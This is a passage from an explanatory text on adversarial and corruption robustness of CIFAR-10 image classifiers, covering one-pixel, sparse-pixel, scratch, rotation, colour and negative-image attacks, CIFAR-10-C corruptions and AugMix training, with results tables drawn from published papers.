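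## Changing a few pixels or adding a thin scratch

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels an attacker can change but lets those pixels take any colour, whereas the 8/255 budget allows a small change to every colour value. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks*, changed a single pixel per image and often caused the network to misclassify it.

### How a search finds the pixel

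Five numbers describe a one-pixel change: the column, the row, and the new red, green and blue values. With 1,024 positions and 16.8 million colours, each image has about 17 billion one-pixel variants. That is far fewer than the 8/255 budget allows, but too many to test one by one.

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that improves a population of candidates by combining them with one another. It needs only the network's probabilities, so the attack is black-box. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), puts the population at 400 candidates. The untargeted version of the search goes like this:

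1. Draw 400 candidates at random, each a list of five numbers.
2. For each candidate, the parent, pick three candidates a, b and c at random and compute a child, a + 0.5 × (b − c).
3. Make the child's change to the original image and run the network on it.
4. If the child leaves the correct class with a lower probability than the parent does, the child takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
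5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations, then use the best candidate.

Here is one child, with invented numbers:

| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 20 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| b | 14 | 8 | 120 | 90 | 250 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 100 | 30 | 150 |
| Child | 14 | 18 | 210 | 70 | 110 |

The steps shrink without a preset schedule. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so b − c is large and a child can land far from a. Once most candidates have gathered around one spot, the differences between them are small, so the search makes only slight changes to position and colour.

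A targeted attack works the same way but keeps the child that gives the target class the higher probability.

### Success rates on two versions of the test set

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG16. The results differ a great deal between the two sets of CIFAR-10 images they used. The success rates below are for untargeted one-pixel attacks.

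| Network | Clean accuracy, Kaggle set | Random search, Kaggle set | Differential evolution, Kaggle set | Differential evolution, original test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 86.94% | 49.70% | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 87.70% | 41.72% | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 85.45% | 15.57% | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The first set comes from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and its images contain more noise than the originals. The Kaggle results also include images that the networks mislabelled before the attack. For the original test set, the team made small changes to two of the network designs, then attacked 500 random images that the networks had labelled correctly, so the last column is the one to compare with other results on CIFAR-10. There, changing one pixel was enough to make the networks mislabel roughly a quarter to a third of the images. Forcing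 one particular wrong label was much harder and succeeded in only 3.56% to 6.00% of attempts on the original set.

The paper's headline figures have also changed between versions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes an early version, in which the attack fooled the networks on 70.97% of images and the networks gave the wrong labels an average probability of 97.47%. In the latest version, these figures are 67.97% and 74.03%. In both versions, the headline success rate is about twice the rate on the original test images.

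The attack succeeds more often when it changes more pixels. On the Kaggle set, changing three pixels raised the success rate on the all-convolutional network from 68.71% to 86.53%, and changing five raised it on Network in Network from 72.85% to 86.34%. Because these results come from different networks, they cannot be used to work out how much the fourth and fifth pixels add.

Surprisingly, the random-search column suggests that harmful pixels are common on two of the three networks. It is hard to say how common, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

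Su and colleagues argue that their result weakens the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which thousands of tiny changes add up. In the linear cat-and-dog classifier from earlier, the weights are all 0.05 in size and colour values run from 0 to 1, so changing one pixel can lower the total of 2.0 by at most 0.15, and an attacker would need to change at least 14 pixels. A network that one pixel can fool must either react far more strongly to that pixel than this classifier would, or have been close to a different answer already. The second is probably common, since most of the original test images withstood the search. The one-pixel attack therefore shows that many small changes adding up is not the only way to cause an error, but it is weak evidence about how the 8/255 attacks work.

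### Why a limit on the number of pixels is harder to search

Under the 8/255 budget, the average of two permitted images is always permitted. An ℓ0 budget lacks this property, called convexity. For example, if the limit is 20 pixels and two images each have 20 changed pixels, with none in common, their average has 40 changed pixels, each altered half as much, and exceeds the limit.

A limit of 20 changed pixels causes trouble for PGD. Each gradient step changes every pixel, and the projection then undoes all but 20 of the changes. The same 20 pixels tend to stay changed each time, even if a quite different set would do more harm. Trying every set is impossible because there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024.

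The gradient is also less reliable here, because it predicts the effect of small changes and turning a pixel from black to white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the correlation between the gradient's prediction and the true effect of changing one more pixel. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and slightly negative on a standard network.

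Until this study, the usual test was Sparse-AutoAttack, which *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) introduced. It combines three attacks. Two are versions of sparse PGD, which gives every pixel a score, uses the gradient to adjust the scores and the colours, and changes only the pixels with the highest scores. If the choice of pixels stays the same for three steps and the network still classifies the image correctly, sparse PGD draws new scores at random. The third attack, Sparse-RS, does not use the gradient. It swaps some of the changed pixels for random others and keeps the swap if the loss improves.

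The new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches. It starts with k random pixels in random colours. At each step it replaces some of them, at first 80% of the set and later only one or two. It chooses pixels at random, but the gradient makes some more likely to be chosen than others. The gradient also determines whether each new pixel's red, green and blue values are set to 0 or 255. The attack then runs the network and keeps the new set only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class has shrunk. It does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

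The most important part of GRS is checking each proposal's real effect before accepting it. When GRS skipped this check and accepted every proposal, the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood it rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

### Accuracy with 5, 10 and 20 changed pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* allows 5 or 10 changed pixels per image for a standard network and 20 (about 2% of the image) for networks trained for robustness. The clean accuracies below come from Zhong and Liu, who appear to have tested the same robust networks.

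| Network | Training | Pixels | Clean accuracy | Under Sparse-AutoAttack | Under GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 5 | – | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 10 | – | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Against ℓ∞ noise | 20 | 84.6% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Against ℓ∞ noise | 20 | 92.4% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Against sparse changes, basic method | 20 | 84.5% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
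| PreAct ResNet-18 | Against sparse changes, TRADES | 20 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Changing ten freely chosen pixels is enough to reduce a standard network's accuracy to almost zero, as AutoAttack does using all 1,024. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ noise helps, but less as more pixels change. One network trained this way kept about 44% accuracy with 5 changed pixels, compared with about 6% for the standard network, but only about 23% with 10 and 4.6% with 20.

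Training against sparse changes works much better. At each training step, Zhong and Liu attack the images with 20 steps of sparse PGD, allowing more changed pixels than in the test (120 for the networks in the table). The TRADES version has an accuracy gap of 31.8 points under GRS, compared with 89.3 for the WideResNet-28-10. The TRADES network's clean accuracy is about 4 points below the 93.9% of an ordinary ResNet-18, a closely related design.

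Earlier attempts failed because the attack used in training was too weak. A network trained with PGD0, a simpler sparse attack, had 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack.

The newer networks show a milder form of the same problem. Sparse PGD leaves the TRADES network with at least 80.5% accuracy, while Sparse-RS, which doesn't use the gradient, leaves it with 61.4%. This gap is a warning sign of gradient masking, and the gradient's predictions on this network correlate negatively with the true effects. GRS still gains something from the gradient, and its designers can't fully explain why. The network still labels more than half of the test images correctly, which is substantial robustness, but the 58.0% is an upper limit. A longer run of an earlier version of GRS reduced it to 55.3%.

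### Scratches placed by a search

Scattered pixels look like faults in a camera sensor. A scratch is closer to something that happens to a printed photograph, and a search can choose its place and colour as well. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, describe a straight scratch with seven numbers: two for each end and three for its colour. A curved scratch takes ten, because it has a third point, P₁, that pulls the line away from the straight path between its ends P₀ and P₂, and a weight W between 0 and 7 that sets the strength of the pull. As t goes from 0 to 1, this formula for a Bézier curve traces the scratch:

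B(t) = [(1 − t)²P₀ + 2(1 − t)tW·P₁ + t²P₂] / [(1 − t)² + 2(1 − t)tW + t²]

The scratch is straight when W = 0. Its middle lies halfway from the straight line to P₁ when W = 1, and seven eighths of the way when W = 7.

Differential evolution then searches for the best numbers, with 50 candidates and 50 generations. Each number in a child has a 70% chance of coming from the combined candidate and otherwise comes from the parent. With two scratches, the list of numbers is twice as long.

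The network was a ResNet-50 with 93.91% accuracy on unaltered images. Jere and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that it had labelled correctly, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the wrong label they had chosen.

| Scratches | Success rate, curved | Pixels covered | Success rate, straight | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.25% | 42 | 61.10% | 27 |
| 2 | 86.50% | 61 | 75.39% | 51 |
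| 3 | 92.06% | 77 | 83.33% | 70 |

If three curved scratches worked as well on the whole test set, accuracy would fall from 93.91% to about 7%. It could fall further, because some failed attempts may have produced a wrong label other than the intended one. The attacks averaged between 456 and 1,140 queries to the network.

The paper's headline success rate for CIFAR-10, 97.20%, is for a different attack that allows colour values below black or above white, which no ordinary image file can store.

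Jere and colleagues also compared one curved scratch with the one-pixel attack on a VGG16 network. The scratch succeeded on 75.79% of images within 2,500 queries, and the one-pixel attack succeeded on 5.63% within 20,000. That 5.63% is far below the 31.40% that Su and colleagues report for VGG16 but close to their 6.00% for targeted attacks, so Jere and colleagues were probably comparing targeted attacks.

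The position of the scratch seems to matter a great deal. An early attempt placed scratches at random, searched only for their colours, and succeeded about 2% of the time. It also used a different search algorithm, so position may not explain the whole difference. Still, we should not expect a scratch that someone copies or draws without running the network to do as much harm as one placed by a search.

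Simple filters undo part of the damage. A median filter replaces each value with the middle value in its 3×3 neighbourhood, which can erase a thin line. It restored the correct label on 47.56% of the scratched CIFAR-10 images, and JPEG compression did so on 24.3% to 36.58%. These rates probably overstate how well the filters work, because the search for scratches did not take them into account.

### Whether people notice

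In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) asked 60 people to compare original CIFAR-10 images with altered versions. Each person had five seconds to give a score from 0 (no difference) to 10 (complete difference). The altered images came from the one-pixel attack, an earlier attack that takes texture into account, and the team's own method, GreedyFool, with 150 images for each.

The one-pixel attack had the highest average score in most of the ten classes, so its changes were usually the easiest to see. GreedyFool had the lowest in every class. It also uses differential evolution, but it divides each candidate's effect on the network by an estimate of how visible the change is. The estimate draws on research into human vision:

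- People notice a change more easily on a smooth area, such as sky, than on a textured one, such as fur.
- On a mid-grey background a change of 3 levels can be visible. On black it takes about 20 levels and on white about 6.
- The eye is most sensitive to changes in green, then red, then blue.

The number of changed pixels is therefore a poor guide to how visible the change is. Of ten example images altered by GreedyFool, eight had a single changed pixel, and the size of that change ranged from 2 to 210 levels. Nobody would see a change of 2 levels, and that picture, an automobile, must already have been very close to the network's decision boundary.

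The study is limited because all the images came from just 15 originals, and people who can compare two versions will spot changes they would miss in a single picture. The scores also measure how different the images look, not whether people could still name the subject. People almost certainly could with one odd pixel, but three scratches over 77 pixels might hide a small bird's head. Jere and colleagues did not test whether people could still recognise their images.

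A one-pixel change is larger on a CIFAR-10 image than it sounds, because the image has only 1,024 pixels. Each pixel is about 0.098% of the image. If a screen shows the image 8 centimetres wide, each pixel is a square 2.5 millimetres across. The same share of a 12-megapixel photograph would be a square of about 108 by 108 pixels.

The share of pixels changed is a poor measure of an attack's strength. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, and changing it leaves most correctly labelled images correctly labelled. Fifty pixels are also about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 photograph, but the attacker can place and colour each one separately. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, changing 50 pixels reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 3.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs.

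Su and colleagues also changed a single pixel in ImageNet photographs of 227 by 227 pixels. This fooled AlexNet, an older network with 57.26% accuracy on unaltered images, on 16.04% of 150 images. AlexNet gave the wrong labels an average probability of only 22.91%, so it probably had low confidence in its original labels for many of those photographs.

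## Rotations, shifts and changes of colour

A rotation combined with a shift has three parameters and a uniform change of colour has two, compared with five for a one-pixel change. With so few parameters, an attacker can search for rotations, shifts and colour changes without gradients. These changes usually far exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

### Choosing the worst rotation

Engstrom and colleagues rotated each CIFAR-10 test image about its centre and then shifted it. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

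u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

where θ is the angle, up to 30 degrees either way, and δu and δv are the shifts, up to 3 pixels each. A 30-degree turn moves a pixel in the middle of the right-hand edge by about 8 pixels, so the permitted rotations displace the edges of a picture much further than the permitted shifts do.

These are the results for a standard ResNet, as percentages of test images labelled correctly:

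| Setting | Rotation and shift | Rotation only | Shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 92.62 | 92.62 | 92.62 |
| One random setting | 60.93 | 75.36 | 88.54 |
| Worst of ten random settings | 20.13 | – | – |
| Worst setting on the full grid | 2.80 | 24.71 | 66.17 |

A single random setting lowers accuracy by 31.69 points. Choosing the worst of the 775 grid settings for each image lowers it by another 58.13, so about two thirds of the total drop comes from the choice of setting. Trying ten random settings per image and keeping the worst is enough to cause most of that further drop.

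The network classifies 20.13% of images correctly at all ten random settings. If every image had the same 60.93% chance at each setting, the figure would be below 1%, but the network classifies some images correctly at almost every setting. For most of these, the full grid still includes a setting that causes an error, and only 2.80% of images are classified correctly across the whole grid. Its angles are 2 degrees apart and its shifts 1.5 pixels apart, so a finer grid might lower that figure further.

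### Why a shift can change the answer

Convolutional networks should cope well with shifts, because when the image moves, the feature maps move with it. Many networks end by averaging each feature map, and the average does not depend on where the high values are.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, trace the failure to subsampling. To save computation, some layers keep only every second value in each direction. A pattern that produces one sharp peak in the feature map can then disappear when the image moves by a single pixel. An invented row of six values shows this:

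| | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 0 0 8 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 8 0 0 |
| Every second value | 0 8 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Every second value after blurring | 0 4 0 | 0 2 2 |
| The blurred values minus 3, with negatives set to zero | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |

Blurring before subsampling spreads the peak over its neighbours, so the total is 4 in both cases. But networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which makes the totals differ again in the last row. Blurring therefore only partly solves the problem.

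A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 subsamples three times, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same only for shifts by multiples of 8 pixels. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, measured how often such a network gives the same label to an image and a copy shifted randomly by up to 3 pixels. Pixels that left one side of the frame came back on the other, so no content was lost. The labels agreed 90.88% of the time, or between 95.06% and 98.19% with blurring, depending on the size of the blur.

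Their own remedy, adaptive polyphase sampling, compares the possible ways to subsample and keeps the one with the largest values overall. In the table, it keeps the even positions of the original and the odd positions of the shifted copy, which gives 0 8 0 both times. Agreement rose to 100%, even before training, and clean accuracy rose from 91.96% to 93.97%.

With ordinary shifts, where part of the picture leaves the frame and black pixels replace it, agreement was 95.12%. The borders caused the disagreement in the remaining 4.88%. Agreement measures only whether the predicted labels match, not whether they are correct.

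Training on shifted images is the other common remedy. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) reports that this training raised agreement from 96.9% to 98.6% for one network with blurring. Azulay and Weiss argue that networks learn this stability only for pictures close to the training images, and the ResNet-18 results support this. When Chaman and Dokmanić flipped the test images top to bottom, agreement for a network trained on shifted images fell from 97.84% to 84.94%, while adaptive polyphase sampling stayed at 100%. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) describes a subsampling layer that also reaches 100% agreement on flipped images, with accuracy 2.1% higher than adaptive polyphase sampling.

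### Why rotations do more harm

Convolution offers no comparable protection against rotation. A kernel that responds to horizontal edges responds weakly or not at all once those edges are vertical, so a network has to learn each orientation from examples, and most CIFAR-10 photographs are upright. What it learns from them carries over poorly to the flipped images, on which the networks that Chaman and Dokmanić tested were 45% to 48% accurate, compared with about 94% on ordinary test images.

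Designers can build a network to handle some rotations. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) adds a branch to CIFAR-10 networks that handles 90-degree rotations the way convolution handles shifts. However, the search by Engstrom and colleagues uses only angles of 30 degrees or less.

### Why gradient search does worse than a grid

An attacker can compute how the loss changes with the angle and the two shifts, and follow that gradient. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with 200 steps per image. The network kept 62.69% accuracy, slightly more than with a single random choice of angle and shifts.

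Plots of the loss against angle and shift for a few images show many low peaks. A gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. Noise attacks rarely get stuck like this, probably because an attacker who can adjust 3,072 colour values, rather than just an angle and two shifts, can usually find some direction in which the loss still rises. The harmful angles are also not all next to each other, so a network may be wrong at 10 degrees, right at 14 and wrong again at 20.

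A grid search avoids the problem because it doesn't use gradients. It runs the network at every setting in the grid, so it also needs no access to the weights.

Testing a defence against rotations and shifts with gradient search alone, as is normal for noise, can overestimate its robustness. A network trained on randomly rotated and shifted images had 85.92% accuracy under gradient search but 58.90% under grid search.

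### Whether the black corners are to blame

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves the same share of the frame black. The network might fail because part of the subject is missing, or because its training images had no black triangles in the corners. Engstrom and colleagues tested both explanations.

To stop rotations and shifts from pushing part of an image out of the frame, the researchers added a wide black margin around every image and trained a new network on these larger images. Its accuracy was 91.81% on unaltered images, 70.23% with a random rotation and shift, and 6.55% with the worst combination on the grid. Missing content therefore explains some of the average damage but little of the worst case. It matters most for shifts, where the worst one lowered accuracy by 8.43 points with the margin and 26.45 without it. Surprisingly,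 the worst rotation did more harm with the margin, reducing accuracy to 12.44% instead of 24.71%.

The attack does not need black corners to work. With the empty areas filled by a mirror image of the picture instead, the original network's accuracy on the grid was 5.37%, against 8.08% with black corners in the same comparison. The paper does not explain why the 8.08% figure differs from the 2.80% in its main test.

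The way the corners are filled affects what a network learns from rotated images. One network trained on rotations with black corners had 59.87% accuracy on the grid when the test images also had black corners, and 40.55% when the corners were mirrored. Some of its apparent robustness to rotation therefore came from training on images with black corners.

### Training on rotated images and taking a vote

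Standard training on CIFAR-10 already includes small random shifts. Engstrom and colleagues added rotations and larger shifts in two ways. Random training applies one random rotation and shift to each image. Worst-of-ten training draws ten random combinations for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. They tried each method with the attacker's limits and with wider limits of 40 degrees and 4 pixels.

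They also tested a vote. The network labels several copies of the image, each turned by a further random angle of up to 15 degrees and shifted slightly, and the most common label is used.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One random setting | Full grid | Full grid, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 7.85% |
| Random, attacker's limits | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% | 69.65% |
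| Random, wider limits | 88.83% | 91.18% | 61.69% | 76.54% |
| Worst of ten, attacker's limits | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| Worst of ten, wider limits | 91.00% | 92.11% | 71.15% | 81.52% |

Networks trained on randomly rotated images are slightly more accurate on such images than on upright ones, presumably because nearly all of their training images were rotated. The search still lowers their accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

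The best combination, worst-of-ten training with wider limits and a vote, has a clean accuracy of 93.40%, slightly above that of the standard network without a vote. It is therefore robust to rotation without the loss of clean accuracy that training against noise usually brings. Voting works only with a suitably trained network. It lowered the standard network's clean accuracy to 80.37%, because that network often mislabels the rotated copies.

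More flexible distortions are harder to resist. StAdv, an attack from 2018, moves every pixel by its own small distance while keeping the distortion smooth, which gives it far more freedom than an attack that sets only three numbers. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) trained a ResNet-34 on StAdv and four other attacks. The network estimates which kind of attack an image has undergone, then uses filters trained for that kind. It labels 93.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 41.1% under StAdv. Training that simply averaged the loss over all five attacks did almost as well under StAdv, at 40.6%.

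### Shifting hue and saturation

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed the colours of images without changing any shapes. They described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value instead of its red, green and blue levels. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is the largest of the red, green and blue levels, a rough measure of brightness. Their attack shifts the hue of every pixel by one amount and the saturation of every pixel by another, and leaves value unchanged.

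For example, an orange-brown pixel with red, green and blue levels of 200, 100 and 50 has a value of 200, its highest level. A third of a turn around the colour wheel makes it green, with levels of 50, 200 and 100. Lowering the saturation from 0.75 to 0.5 then makes the green paler, with levels of 100, 200 and 133, but the value is still 200.

The search works like this:

1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole colour wheel.
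2. Draw a saturation shift at random between −i/1000 and +i/1000, where i is the number of trials so far.
3. Apply both shifts to every pixel and run the network.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 trials in total.

The saturation range starts at zero and widens slowly, so the search tends to find images whose colours are different but not unnaturally strong or faint.

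A search over two colour settings cut a VGG16 network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against noise did little better, at 8.4%. The first trial, which shifts only the hue, changed the label of more than 14% of the images, so most of the damage comes from being able to try many settings, as with rotation. The search could also force a chosen wrong label in 35.4% of cases, or about three of the nine wrong labels for an average image.

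Training on randomly recoloured images as well as the originals raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1%, with a clean accuracy of 89.9%. As with random rotations, this was much better than no defence, but accuracy under the attack was still more than 20 points below clean accuracy.

Xie and colleagues trained another ResNet-34 on two noise attacks and five colour attacks, one of them the hue and saturation attack. It reached 68.7% accuracy under that attack, while a second network, trained on the average loss over all seven attacks, reached 59.2%. Both networks had 93.7% clean accuracy. The tests differ, so the 68.7% does not show a lack of progress since 2018. Xie and colleagues appear to have used 10 steps per image instead of up to 1,000 trials, which may make their networks look more robust than they are. Still, their version of the attack is not weak, since it reduced the accuracy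 of a network from an earlier defence, trained without these colour attacks, to 3.5%.

### Colour-inverted images

A photographic negative is made without any search, by replacing every colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 − x, so black turns white and orange turns blue. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, tested five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 negatives. Accuracy fell from 78.24% to 38.55% for the shallowest network and from 84.01% to 47.88% for the deepest. All five stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers attribute this to the variety of colours within each class, since a network that has seen birds of many colours cannot rely on one colour to recognise them.

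In a follow-up, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network can learn to ignore the inversion. A network trained only on ordinary images scored 79.7% on ordinary test images and 38.7% on negatives. With negatives added to its training, it scored 78.3% on ordinary images and 78.5% on negatives.

The network could recognise negatives of a class without having trained on negatives of that class. When the researchers trained it on negatives of nine classes and tested it on negatives of the tenth, accuracy averaged 75.8%. Accuracy was 15.6% without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread.

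They then deliberately mislabelled the negatives in training, so that a negative cat was labelled a deer and a negative automobile a bird. The network learned these labels too, giving the expected label to 75.4% of ordinary test images and 75.7% of negatives. A convolutional network evidently has no built-in tendency to treat a picture and its negative as the same object, but it learns to do so if they share a label in training.

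### Whether the altered image keeps its label

A CIFAR-10 label records what kind of object is in the photograph. None of the ten classes is defined by colour or orientation, so rotating or recolouring an image does not change its correct label. The main objection to scoring networks against that label is that the altered image may no longer contain enough information for anyone to name the object, in which case it is unfair to count the network's answer as an error.

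This objection is weak for rotations. Engstrom and colleagues did not test people, but even when they padded the images so that nothing was cropped, the grid search reduced accuracy to 6.55%. Interpolation blurs a rotated image slightly, but training on randomly transformed images raised accuracy on rotated images above 90%, so the blur cannot have removed much of the information needed to classify them.

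It is less clear whether people can still recognise recoloured images. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that people classify objects mainly by shape and that the objects in their examples remain recognisable, but they did not test this with people either. Keeping value constant also does not keep perceived brightness constant, since pure yellow and pure blue have the same value but blue looks much darker. A blue bird against a white sky could become a yellow one that is hard to see, especially at 32 by 32 pixels. The 69.1% accuracy after colour training shows that at least that share of the images stayed identifiable at every colour setting the search tried.

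Hosseini and Poovendran also describe their images as natural-looking, but there is evidence against this. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, used the same attack on ImageNet photographs and asked 74 people to rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Recoloured images averaged −1.063 and untouched ones 0.921. The attack was aimed at a robust network, which may have required stronger changes than a standard one, and the photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10 images. The ratings show that people notice the recolouring, but they don't measure whether people can still name the object.

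The case for keeping an image's original label is weakest for negatives. In the 2017 study, ten people identified 97.31% of colour-inverted traffic signs and 98.48% of ordinary ones, but they had a chart of the possible signs in front of them, and traffic signs have bold, simple shapes that a 32-pixel image of a cat lacks. Hosseini and Poovendran consider negatives harder for people to recognise than recoloured images.

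## Blur, noise, weather and other designed corruptions

Searching for a harmful rotation or colour requires a network on which to try each setting. CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, is instead the same for every network. Its main set has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray extreme values, as from bit errors)
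- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types has five levels of severity, and each level covers all 10,000 test images, for a total of 750,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one extra type per group for use while developing a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some researchers average over all 19 types.

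### How two corruptions work

The software library YAMLE contains a lightly adapted version of the original code. For Gaussian noise, this code adds a random amount to every colour value and cuts off anything below black or above white. The random amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10, 15, 20, 23 or 26 levels, depending on severity. Even at the mildest setting, about 43% of the changes exceed the 8 levels that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows.

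The contrast corruption has no randomness. It moves each colour value x towards m, the image's average for that colour:

x′ = m + c · (x − m)

The factor c is 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 at severities 1 to 5. If the average red value is 120, a red value of 200 becomes 180 at severity 1 and 132 at severity 5. A picture that used all the levels from 0 to 255 spans only about 38 levels at severity 5.

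### Averaging the results

The usual score is a plain average over types c and severities s:

perturbed accuracy = (1/75) · Σ_c Σ_s A(c, s)

where A(c, s) is the share of images labelled correctly. Some papers instead report mean corruption error, or mCE. For each type, this divides the network's total error E over the five severities by that of a baseline network f₀, and then averages the 15 ratios:

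mCE = (1/15) · Σ_c [ Σ_s E(c, s; f) / Σ_s E(c, s; f₀) ]

Average accuracy and mCE can show different amounts of improvement. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), training on noisy images raised average accuracy by 5.64 points but improved mCE by less than 2%. Error on foggy images almost tripled, from 10.03% to 28.06%, and mCE gives that ratio the same weight as a large gain on a harder corruption.

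Neither score measures the worst case, since a picture that a network mislabels under only one of the 75 alterations still contributes 74/75 to the average. A CIFAR-10-C score does not depend on the strength of an attack, though, so nobody can lower it later by finding a stronger one. The main risk is that developers train on images that resemble the test corruptions.

### The gap for ordinary networks

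In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026), a ResNet-18 correctly labels 96.12% of unaltered images and 78.19% of corrupted ones, a gap of 17.93 points. Both figures are averages over three training runs, and the second also averages over all 19 corruption types. The network's training differs slightly from the standard method because it favours weights that still work well when slightly changed. The accuracy of the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench falls from 94.78% to 73.46%, a gap of 21.32 points.

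Yin and colleagues break down the results for another standard WideResNet-28-10, which has 96.26% accuracy on clean images and averages 77.28% under corruption. Their 15 corruption types include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost. Each corruption figure is an average over the five severities.

| Group | Accuracy by type |
|---|---|
| Noise | impulse 54.28%, shot 67.73%, speckle 70.41% |
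| Blur | glass 56.77%, Gaussian 72.73%, zoom 80.46%, motion 80.79%, defocus 84.56% |
| Weather | snow 85.05%, fog 89.97%, brightness 94.93% |
| Digital | pixelation 73.17%, JPEG 80.09%, contrast 82.25%, elastic 86.00% |

On average, noise lowers accuracy the most and weather the least, but the effect varies widely with severity. In fog, accuracy falls only from 96.06% to 90.72% over the first four severity levels, then drops to 74.29% at the fifth.

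The table also shows that this network can label no more than 54.28% of the images correctly in all 75 of their altered versions, because that is its average accuracy under impulse noise alone.

### AugMix

A network trained on one corruption often learns that particular corruption and little else. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore train on random mixtures of simple transformations, such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. They leave out anything that overlaps with the test, including contrast, brightness, noise and blur. For each training image, the method works like this:

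1. Choose between one and three transformations at random, each with a random strength, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times from the original image, to get three altered versions.
3. Average the three versions with random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the result with the original in a random proportion, so that the picture does not drift too far from a natural one.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 to make a second mixture.
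6. Run the network on the original and both mixtures, and compute the loss.

The loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, y is the label and λ is a weight. The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. The second is the consistency term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three sets of probabilities disagree. With M as their average,

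JS = ⅓ · [KL(p₀ ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M)]

In an invented example, the network chooses between "cat" and "dog" and gives "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for the three images. The average is 0.7, the three KL terms are 0.116, 0.026 and 0.192, and JS is 0.111. JS would be zero if all three probabilities were equal. TRADES has a similar term, but it compares the original with an attacked image, which takes many gradient steps to find, while AugMix only needs random draws.

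The gains were large on all four networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C:

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, AugMix | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 93.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| DenseNet | 94.2% | 95.1% | 69.3% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 72.5% | 89.1% |

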